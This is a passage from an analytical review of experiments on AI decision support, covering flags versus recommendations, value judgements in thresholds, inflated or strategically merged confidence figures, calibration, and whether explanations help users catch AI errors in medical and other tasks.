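The bottom rows also show a drawback of flags. Clinicians' adherence to the unbiased model fell from 2.74 with instructions to 1.57 with flags, so flags seem to weaken good advice as well as bad. Non-experts did not significantly follow flags from either model. Their decisions stayed fair, but they would have stayed fair with no AI at all. They may simply have disregarded the flags, so calling this leeway gives the flags too much credit. The clinicians' results are more encouraging because they followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended calling the police so often.

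The two forms differed in more than their wording. Participants in the instruction groups got a message on every call, while those in the flag groups got one only on some calls. The summaries also stated race and religion outright, which may have put participants on their guard, so the researchers can't rule out that participants had biases of their own that a name or an accent would have brought out.

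### Later experiments

Wording bad advice as a description does not always reduce its influence. In Vicente and Matute's (2023) *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, psychology students decided whether simulated tissue samples, made of dark and light cells, were positive or negative for an invented disease. For some students, an AI assistant put a label, "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", above each sample, but it never told them what to do. The label was wrong on ten of the 60 samples. Students with the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students without them. The label gave the answer students were asked for, so agreeing with it was the same as following a recommendation. A hotline worker who sees a flag for violence, by contrast, still has to decide how to respond.

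Recommendations have continued to influence people since GPT-2. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI models that favoured candidates of particular races. Without suggestions, people's choices showed little bias. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its picks about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Wilson and colleagues also report that, under some conditions, the bias influenced even people who thought the recommendations were poor.

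A recommendation can change how someone decides without making their decisions any less accurate. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared designs built around a recommendation with designs built around weighing hypotheses. Performance was identical, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they were satisfied, and they made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Signal detection theory, which they used, explains how this can happen by separating a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the amount of evidence the person requires before answering "yes". If a nurse starts to require less evidence of an emergency before calling for help, ten missed emergencies might become ten needless calls, and a hospital that measured only accuracy would not notice because the total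 number of errors would stay the same.

There is also a good case for recommendations. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested people with expert training on decisions in medical emergencies. A summary of the patient's information together with a recommendation improved their decisions compared with no AI, while the summary alone made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Recommendations that conflicted with a participant's first idea often led them to reconsider, which a neutral summary may not do. Participants did not simply obey the recommendations, since some received correct ones and still decided wrongly. This experiment is the closest of the later ones to Adam and colleagues' comparison, and the more prescriptive design did better.

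People don't always follow advice they trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots stated their opinions more often, but donations were much the same in all three groups. People may be harder to sway on a decision about what they care about than on a judgment about what is in a tissue sample, but a single experiment can't establish that.

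### Whose values a recommendation carries

There may be something wrong with following a recommendation even if it is accurate, unbiased and easy to understand. Zeiser (2024) locates the problem in attributability, the sense in which a decision is someone's own because it reflects their value judgements (*Owning Decisions*). Attributability differs from accountability, which concerns who deserves blame, and from answerability, which concerns who can explain and justify the decision. For example, a manager can be accountable for an employee's decision without having made it.

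Zeiser gives the example of Susan, a recruiter who wants diversity and a gender balance but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She uses a tool that ranks applicants without showing how it weighs experience against education. If she follows the ranking, the choice of candidate depends on values she has never endorsed, which Zeiser calls an attributability gap. The gap remains even if the tool's weighting happens to match her values, because she doesn't know that it does.

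Any recommendation assumes an aim, some acceptable means, and a way of weighing the downsides. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o received the same information about investment products, but GPT-4 Turbo recommended an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a conservative one. Neither model was necessarily wrong about the products, since how much risk to take for a higher return depends largely on what the saver wants.

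The source of a disagreement is harder to identify in medicine. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the records of 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, for which surgery and waiting both carry risks. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended a surgical clip in 17 cases and Claude in 9. When the prompt read as if the patient had written it, all three recommended clipping much less often. The models may have weighed or estimated the risks differently, and a doctor who saw only "clip" or "don't clip" couldn't tell which.

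The Public Safety Assessment gives US judges scores for the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a violent one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes how a fixed formula then combines these scores with other information, including the jurisdiction's resources and tolerance for risk, to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. The recommendation the judge sees therefore already includes a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges agreed with the recommendation about 70% of the time. They would have made many of those decisions anyway, so the figure doesn't measure influence. More direct evidence comes from work by Albright, which *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites as showing that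 recommendations changed judges' risk preferences in bail decisions.

People often adopt other people's values at work. A nurse who follows a protocol, for example, has usually not endorsed the trade-offs behind it, and this is generally accepted. Zeiser agrees that some outsourcing is unavoidable, but argues that machine learning involves many value-laden choices that developers make by intuition and seldom write down. The risk tolerance in the bail formula belongs to a jurisdiction, which can explain, defend and change it. But Zeiser also discusses systems that learn to recommend breast cancer treatments from other doctors' past choices. Their recommendations blend the values of many doctors, none of whom decided how this patient's side effects should count, so there is nobody to ask about that judgment.

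### Three remedies

Zeiser considers three ways to keep a decision the user's own: letting users endorse the system's values, giving them purely descriptive output, and letting them adjust the values themselves.

Users can endorse the values only if they can find out what they are. Zeiser doubts that current methods of explaining AI models reveal enough, because a heat map can show which part of a scan influenced a model without showing whether it was reasonable to rely on that part. A simple flag, however, can be explained briefly. A screen might add: "Flagged because the risk is above 10%. This threshold treats one timely call as worth nine needless ones." This gives a nurse a value judgment to agree or disagree with, which a red dot alone does not. But the explanation doesn't help a nurse who disagrees and has no way to act on that disagreement.

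Descriptive output usually leaves users more room to decide by their own values than an instruction does. If a model classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the patient and doctor can still remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Zeiser's main objection to relying on this is that descriptions depend on values too. Developers make hidden choices about what to predict, which data to use and what standard of fairness to apply. The ward's figure of 0.18, for example, doesn't include a night of severe pain, however much a nurse cares about it. A more practical worry, raised by the experimental evidence, is that people may ignore a description or get less help from it.

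Adjustable values are the most promising remedy when the value is a threshold. Zeiser draws on McDougall, who wants medical AI to adapt to each patient's values, and on Gal, who ranks digital assistants by how paternalistic they are. The least paternalistic carry out the preferences users state, others offer a menu, and the most paternalistic use people's data to predict what they want. Zeiser prefers the first two, since users can hardly endorse values a system has guessed.

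A hospital could set a nurse's threshold with one question: "For a patient at the borderline, how many needless calls would you accept for each call that was needed?" If the answer is n, the nurse thinks one needed call is worth n needless ones, so B = nH and the threshold H / (H + B) becomes

1 / (n + 1).

The nurse with a threshold of 0.10 would answer nine, and the nurse with a threshold of 0.25 would answer three. At a risk of 0.18, only the first would therefore see a flag, but both would get a clear signal based on their own values.

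People are more likely to think about the average rate of false alarms than the rate at the borderline, which is higher because patients who only just qualify for a flag are at lower risk than the average flagged patient. If a hospital asks nurses what share of all alerts may be false and sets the threshold to produce that share, borderline patients will generate more needless calls than the nurses meant to accept. The CHARTwatch team's target, that 40% of alerted patients should be true cases, was an average of this kind.

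If each nurse chooses the threshold, a patient's care will depend on who is on duty. A ward could instead agree on one threshold, or a doctor could set it with the patient, but either would make the decision less the nurse's own. Zeiser allows for this by treating attributability as a matter of degree and leaving open which decisions call for it. The company may have hired Susan specifically for her judgement, while a ward may reasonably prefer consistency.

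A threshold slider also leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including the definition of deterioration. It works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the model overstates every risk twofold, a nurse who chooses a threshold of 0.10 will get flags for patients whose real risk is just over 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 is right for someone who would accept 19 needless calls for each needed one, but this nurse said they would accept nine.

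## Confidence figures adjusted to change decisions

The most accurate probability available may not be the best one to display, even if thresholds work only with calibrated probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made advice look more confident than its accuracy justified, and the people who saw the inflated figures gave more accurate answers.

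### Inflating a figure to improve the answer

Their method predicts how people respond to advice and then works backwards to the display that should produce the best responses.

1. Collect responses. Between 49 and 79 people per task answered 32 two-way questions, such as which of two periods a painting came from or which of two US cities a photograph showed. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a marker on the same scale, and could then move their own mark.
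2. Model the behaviour. People changed their response only about half the time, so the researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move and another to predict how far.
3. Alter the confidence. Using these two networks, they searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would most improve people's predicted final answers.
4. Test the altered figures on new people.

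The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice. It was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers told participants this. It was also roughly calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.074.

The alteration starts from the log-odds of the advice, A = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of one of the two answers. A is positive if the advice favours that answer and negative if it favours the other. The screen then displays

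g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)(α|A| + β))).

Here α scales the confidence and β adds a fixed amount to it. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives back the original probability. The advice never switches sides, because the formula keeps the sign of A.

With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a true 60% gives an A of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Adding 1 gives 1.41, which converts back to about 80%. The same settings turn 75% into 89% and 90% into 96%, and they never display a recommendation with less than 73% confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues also arrived at a large β, which suggests that people benefit little from advice below a certain level of confidence.

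They recruited 50 people per task and randomly gave each person either the original or the inflated figures. In the United States, accuracy rose on nearly all of the four tasks. In a British replication with two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the inflated figures (8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities). The figures for single tasks are rough because each group had only about 25 people, but the gain across both countries is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.009).

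The adjusted figures worked because the advice was more accurate than people's own judgment, so almost anything that made them defer more would have helped. The advice was right 90% of the time on paintings and 87% on cities, while people in the earlier data were right 64% and 71% of the time on their own. The researchers' simulations fit this explanation, since the predicted gain falls from 3.1 points when the advice is right 85% of the time to 0.7 points at 75%.

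The method also treats both kinds of wrong answer as equally bad. That is fair in a quiz, but a collector might buy a painting only if it is at least 75% likely to be Baroque. If the true figure is 60% and the screen shows 80%, the collector buys a painting they would otherwise have turned down. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a designer could give serious mistakes more weight when choosing α and β. The figure on the screen would then depend on the designer's view of which mistakes matter.

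The paper acknowledges that in its experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and says that it doesn't propose the method for practical use.

### A true figure can steer too

Requiring every displayed probability to be calibrated would rule out this kind of inflation, but a designer could still steer people. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must report the result of any investigation honestly, and the judge is perfectly rational and knows what the prosecutor wants, but the prosecutor can still double the number of convictions by choosing what to investigate.

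The same numbers can describe a hospital where 30 of every 100 patients are ill, a doctor treats anyone whose risk of illness is at least 50%, and a test identifies exactly who is ill. The doctor sees only an alert, and the alert's designer wants as many patients treated as possible.

| Who triggers an alert | Risk if alerted | Risk if not alerted | Patients treated per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 30% | 0 |
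| The 30 ill patients | 100% | 0% | 30 |
| The 30 ill patients and 3/7 of the 70 healthy ones | 50% | 0% | 60 |

The broadest alert covers all 30 ill patients and three-sevenths of the 70 others, which is another 30. Half of these 60 patients are ill, so the screen can truthfully display "50% risk" beside each of their names. Calibration limits how many patients can be shown this figure. The displayed risks must average 30% across all patients, so at most 0.30/0.50, or 60%, of them can be shown as 50%.

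A doctor who treats at 50% thinks a needless treatment does as much harm as a needed one does good, so the 30 needless treatments cancel out the 30 needed ones. By the doctor's own values, the result is no better than treating nobody, although every figure was true and every decision was sensible given the figure. The designer's motive need not be sinister, since a hospital that fears missed cases more than its doctors do has the same reason to prefer a broad alert.

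Explaining Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula to users lets them convert the displayed 80% back to 60%. But a doctor who knows exactly how the broad alert works still can't tell which 30 of the 60 patients are ill, because the alert has merged the two groups.

*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) gives a simpler case of merging. Suppose half of all patients have a 30% risk and half have a 90% risk. A screen could display each patient's own figure or 60% for everyone, and both displays would be perfectly calibrated. A doctor who treats patients at 50% risk or above would treat half of them if shown the first display and all of them if shown the second.

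In practice, a calibration standard has to allow some error, and Feng and Tang study how a designer could exploit that allowance when users take the figures at face value. In the hospital example, an average error of five percentage points would let the designer get 70 patients treated instead of 60, by displaying a 50% risk when the real risk is 43%. An error of 7.4 points, the level in Vodrahalli and colleagues' original advice, would raise the number to about 75. But Feng and Tang also construct a case in which both designer and user do better with a small allowance than with perfect calibration.

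Checking a forecaster's record would not expose the merging. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives an example in which each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. An honest forecaster therefore announces an 80% or a 20% chance of rain. A vaguer one announces 60% or 40%. For example, the forecaster can say 60% on a group of days in which two have a real chance of 80% for every one with 20%. Both forecasters pass a calibration test, while one who announces 100% and 0% fails. Yet someone who cancels a picnic only when the chance of rain reaches 70% would never cancel on the vaguer forecasts. Jain and Perchet prove that an expert who knows the true probabilities, and faces a large enough penalty for failing the test, can in the long run gain as much as the sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

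Calibration alone does not separate informing from steering. The false figures in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study helped people answer correctly, and the hospital alert leaves the doctor no better off even though it is accurate. It also matters how much of the model's information reaches the user and who decides which figures to merge. Merging is harmless when it follows the user's own threshold, as with a flag that each nurse sets, because the user would make the same decisions with the full figures.

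### Calibration that allows for what the user knows

A calibrated figure can also mislead a careful user without anyone intending it. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) traces this to the user's own knowledge. In an invented example, a nurse uses a screen that displays either 20% or 40%. The nurse has usually formed an impression of the patient before looking at it, and a model that is calibrated across all patients may not be calibrated among those the nurse is worried about.

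| | Screen displays 20% | Screen displays 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse is worried | 12 of 20 deteriorate (60%) | 36 of 80 deteriorate (45%) |
| Nurse is not worried | 8 of 80 deteriorate (10%) | 4 of 20 deteriorate (20%) |
| All patients | 20 of 100 deteriorate | 40 of 100 deteriorate |

The bottom row shows that the model is perfectly calibrated. The nurse's worry is informative too, since 48 of the 100 patients who worry the nurse deteriorate and only 12 of the others do. But among the patients who worry the nurse, those with the lower figure are in more danger. This could happen if worry about a high-scoring patient mostly reflects laboratory results that the model already uses, while worry about a low-scoring patient reflects something only the nurse can see. For these patients, the sensible reaction of being more alarmed by 40% than by 20% would be a mistake. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez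 prove that in such situations no user who trusts higher figures more can make the best possible decisions.

Their remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the user's own confidence. Where the screen used to display 20% and 40%, a worried nurse would see 60% and 45%, and an unworried nurse would see 10% and 20%. The display changes to suit the user, as in Vodrahalli and colleagues' method, but every figure is still true. However, the system has to ask for the nurse's judgement first, and it needs enough past cases at each level of worry to calculate the frequencies.

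So far the practical gains look small. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez had 703 people play a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw the AI's confidence that it was red, and could then change their guess. The researchers controlled which cards players saw to vary how well the players' confidence aligned with the AI's. In the groups with better alignment, players who began with the wrong guess ended with the right one at least 15 percentage points more often, but those groups had also seen different cards. A cleaner comparison, which kept the cards the same and changed only the AI's figures, showed an improvement of about two percentage points.

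*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that people can more efficiently learn how best to use an AI's advice when its confidence fits well with their own. Data from two earlier studies of people suggest that this advantage remains when the fit is imperfect.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Later experiments give less reason to inflate confidence. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified US cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was calibrated, 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 points when it was underconfident.

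This seems to contradict Vodrahalli and colleagues, who also used photographs of cities. The quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference. People working alone were right about 65% of the time on Li and colleagues' photographs, so an AI that was right 70% of the time was barely better, and extra deference led them to accept more of its mistakes. Inflated confidence helps when the AI is much more accurate than the user, but a designer may not know whether that is true for a particular nurse and patient.

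Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognized it as overconfident. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants about the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence and gave them feedback during ten practice questions. This time 74% recognized the overconfidence, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its correct advice. Participants' accuracy did not significantly improve. Warning people that a confidence figure is distorted may therefore lead them to rely on the AI too little instead of too much.

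In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic result, partly as a reply to Vodrahalli and colleagues. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, then saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence was "calibrated" and by only 2 points where it was "miscalibrated". People tended to accept wrong answers labelled high-confidence and reject right ones labelled low-confidence.

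The experiment by Fregosi and colleagues is weaker evidence against inflating confidence figures than it appears. They call an answer calibrated if it is right and confident or wrong and unconfident, so their calibrated labels practically reveal which answers to trust. Their miscalibrated labels mark wrong answers as confident and right ones as unconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula raises all confidence figures but keeps them in order, so stronger advice still looks stronger. The experiment does show that people follow confidence labels even when the labels are backwards, which should worry anyone who plans to adjust them.

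*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement drifts towards the confidence an AI displays. This brought some people's self-confidence closer to their actual accuracy and moved other people's further from it. A designer who inflates a confidence figure to win more trust for the AI's advice may also affect judgements that the user makes without that advice.

### Correcting for a known misreading

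The best defence of altering a confidence figure is that communication should be judged by what the user ends up believing. If people reliably read 90% as 80%, displaying 90% for a true risk of 80% gives them the right belief, and the accurate figure gives them a wrong one. Vodrahalli and colleagues hint at this argument when they suggest that users may not fully grasp what a confidence of 0.7 means, and that changing the number could be a useful nudge.

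Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, built a display on this idea. They used a curve from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. It gives the weight w(p) that people attach to a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, a value taken from a survey of US respondents, people treat 90% as about 79% and 18% as about 24%. The correction reverses this by displaying the figure that people would treat as the true one. A ward screen that used it would display a true 18% as roughly 11%.

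In the experiments, 150 people decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity based on a rain forecast, and 175 decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the model barely changed how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. Adding the correction made decisions follow the predictions more closely, while people's stated trust in the system stayed about the same.

Closer tracking is a form of agreement, so it doesn't establish that the correction conveyed the truth better. Nobody asked participants what they took the figures to mean. The curve raises the same doubt because researchers commonly estimate such curves from choices between gambles. A person who pays a lot to turn a 90% chance into a certainty may understand 90% perfectly well and simply value certainty. Correcting that person's "perception" would override a preference. Vodrahalli and colleagues' procedure has the same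 gap, since it adjusts the figure until people's answers improve without measuring how they interpret it. Asking users what probability they take the figure to mean would show whether the correction moved their estimates closer to the true number.

Even a real tendency to misread figures varies between people. If the true risk is 18% and the screen shows a corrected 11%, a nurse who takes figures literally and calls the doctor at any risk above 15% would wait. Nizri and colleagues list their single value of γ as a limitation, and Vodrahalli and colleagues also applied one formula to everyone. Fitting the correction to each user would help in principle, but two nurses discussing the same patient might then see different numbers, neither of them the model's estimate.

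Users can also learn to correct for misleading confidence figures. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answers were right, and received feedback. They learned to adjust for overconfidence and underconfidence, and even for an AI that was more often right when it reported low confidence. Once users have learned to read a displayed 80% as 60%, the inflation has no effect unless the designer inflates the figure further. The learning was probably easier than it would be on a hospital ward, because the confidence scores were so informative that an ideal observer could have judged the AI's answers with 97% accuracy. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), displaying the least accurate classifier's confidence made people's final answers worse, even though they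 received feedback after each of 192 images. That classifier was also the most poorly calibrated, so either its low accuracy or its poor calibration could have been responsible.

The defence therefore holds only for a misreading that is real, widely shared and stable, and a misreading is unlikely to last among people who use a system every day and see what happens to their patients. Even then, whether good intentions justify showing a false figure is a question about epistemic paternalism. Designers who find such a misreading can first try a true display that is harder to misread, such as a picture of 100 patients with 18 shaded. This could help the nurses who misread 18% without misleading those who read it correctly.

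## Explanations, and whether the user answers first

A nurse who sees only "0.18" on the screen can't check the reasons behind it, so designers often add an explanation. If the explanation reads "Main factors: falling oxygen level, rising heart rate", a nurse who notices that the oxygen sensor has slipped off the patient's finger can discount the warning. An explanation such as "This pattern is consistent with clinical deterioration" gives the nurse nothing more to check, though it may make the figure seem better supported.

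An explanation that users can check should help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. One that only makes the output more persuasive will lead them to accept more of both. Average accuracy can't distinguish the two. Let q be the share of cases in which the AI is right, g the accuracy that an explanation adds in those cases, and h the accuracy it removes when the AI is wrong. The average effect is

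qg − (1 − q)h,

which is positive whenever q > h / (g + h). If g and h are both five percentage points and the AI is right 80% of the time, explanations raise accuracy by three points without making anyone better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers therefore have to compare advice with and without an explanation, and report the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong.

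Many studies of explanations never test them on people. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review that found 37 studies of explainable AI for skin-cancer images, of which only three measured the effect on human performance or confidence. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, reported by Michigan Engineering, found that explanations were less effective than regulators had hoped at helping clinicians recognise bad advice.

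### Lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with lay people and with doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI that was right on ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and, depending on their group, also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model from 2023. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging alone.

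| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, which is what persuasion would produce. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong (the extra loss was statistically significant). By the formula above, the written explanation helps lay users on average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so reporting only the last column would have made the written explanations look like a success.

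Poor explanations also worked. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, lay people gained about 12 points more from a low-quality written explanation than from a low-quality heat map. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. In one case the AI mistook an atypical but harmless mole for melanoma and explained that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay reader may not know, as a dermatologist does, that some harmless moles are lopsided.

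The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in a diagnosis for each photograph, with photographs covering 34 conditions. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, though the difference between the two could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, however they were displayed.

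In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu explains the contrast by saying that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may take it as another reason to believe the answer. That is plausible, but the physicians' resilience is less impressive than it looks, because they were right only 11.5% of the time and had almost no accuracy to lose. Many of them could have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one without changing the scores.

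The physicians' confidence is better evidence that explanations helped them check. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

An experiment in radiology seems to contradict the finding that doctors do best with a bare prediction. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.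 Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more often than those who saw the bare diagnosis, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list.

When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 63 to 80% of the time with the list, and 25 to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's mistakes. It may have helped compared with the list, but it brought no visible improvement over giving no explanation. These figures are uncertain because the step-by-step advice was wrong on only four of the 20 cases, and the formats were not all wrong on the same cases.

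A simpler explanation for much of the 7.2-point advantage is that the radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice. GPT-4's diagnoses were right on 80% of the cases when it was asked for step-by-step reasoning, 75% when it was asked only for a diagnosis, and 65% when it was asked for a list and only the first item counted. Spitzer and colleagues checked the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On these, radiologists' accuracy was 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. These cases left less room for improvement, since radiologists without AI got 78% of them right. A regression across all cases that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning over the bare diagnosis (p = 0.016), so the reasoning may have had some effect of its own.

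The two experiments therefore conflict less than their headlines do. Xu and colleagues used a separate image model for the predictions and had GPT-4V supply reasons afterwards, so the advice was equally good whatever the explanation. Their comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, while the radiology result combines it with the effect of the advice.

The users and the material also differed. Radiologists were reading scans in their own field, and the reasoning cited facts they could look up in the written history, such as a patient's years of blindness in one eye. A phrase like "irregular border" is harder to check because it restates a judgement about the photograph. This is consistent with the idea that explanations help people who can test them, but neither experiment varied how checkable an explanation was.

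### How far people over-trust explained advice

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion more directly. In the study, 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital chose drugs for 15 written cases by dividing 100 points among five options. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, with or without an explanation, and divided the points again. The AI was right 73.4% of the time. When it was right, explanations raised the average number of points on the correct drug from 87.4 to 93.7. When it was wrong, they lowered that average from 14.3 to 9.4. Overall, explanations raised it by about 3.3 points.

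Khanna and colleagues used the size of each student's shift to work out how accurate the student was treating the AI as being. A student with no idea puts 20 points on each drug. If the AI is right 73% of the time, that student should move to 73 points on its recommendation, and one who moves to 88 is acting as if the AI were right 88% of the time. When the AI's advice was correct, students who saw explanations treated it as 88.2% accurate on average. The study's headline figure of 15.2 points of excess trust is the difference between 88.2 and 73.

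That figure overstates the effect of the explanations. Tables in *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by the same team, show that students treated correct advice as 83.9% accurate even without an explanation, so explanations account for only 4.3 of the 15.2 points. The benchmark also assumes explanations provide no evidence about whether the advice is correct. A student who reads a good reason for choosing a drug has more to go on than the AI's track record, and should consider the advice more than 73% likely to be correct.

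Wrong advice is a fairer test, because an explanation that exposed the error would lower trust. Trust instead rose from 75.8% to 79.2%.

Other work suggests that explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain. A study cited in *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* found that explanations made clinicians more confident than AI support alone did, but no more accurate.

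Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations selectively, for example only when the AI is confident. They simulated this but didn't test it on people. In the earlier draft, the cut-off is 85% confidence. That would cover 45% of cases, and the AI would be right in 91% of those. They estimate a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for explaining everything.

The simulated gain is doubtful. If explanations help by 6.3 points when the AI is right and hurt by 4.9 when it is wrong, they do more harm than good only where the AI is right less than 44% of the time. An AI that is right in 73% of all cases and 91% of the confident ones is still right in about 58% of the rest, so explanations should help there too. If their effects are the same at every level of confidence, explaining only the confident cases would gain about 2.4 points, less than explaining every case. That policy would do better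 only if explanations helped much more when the AI is confident.

Users might also learn to take a missing explanation as a sign of doubt. Students in the experiment could not have learned this, because each saw explanations on either every case or none. Selective explanation also has a long-term drawback if *Critical Engagement* is right that transparency can help practitioners improve their medical practice. Withholding reasons because people may believe them raises a separate question of epistemic paternalism.

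### Answering before seeing the AI

Another approach keeps the explanation the same but changes when people see it. The nurse records a judgement before seeing 0.18 and its explanation, and may then revise it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, the use of design features that interrupt quick acceptance and make users think. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) cite evidence in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* that such features can reduce automation bias.

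Xu and colleagues recommend that users answer before seeing the AI's advice, but their evidence for this is mixed. Half of their participants judged each image before seeing the advice, while the other half saw it at once and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians.

Xu and colleagues report that people deferred less when they answered before seeing the AI. They count a person as deferential if that person was right only on images where the AI was right. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, which was not statistically significant, and the share of deferential physicians by 19 points when they had written explanations. Xu and colleagues also state that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw it first. The measure of deference is poor for the physicians,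 though, because at an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, roughly three-quarters of them would miss two cases in a row without looking at the AI, and so would count as deferential simply because they didn't know the answers.

The students in Khanna and colleagues' study all answered first, and wrong advice still changed their answers a lot. Those who began with the right drug gave it about 80 points on average. That fell to 36 after wrong advice without an explanation, and to 21 after wrong advice with one. Much of the shift to 36 was reasonable. A student who gave one drug 80 points and the AI's choice 10 should lower the first to about 40 on learning what an AI with this record recommends. The further fall to 21 is harder to defend, because the explanation supported a wrong answer.

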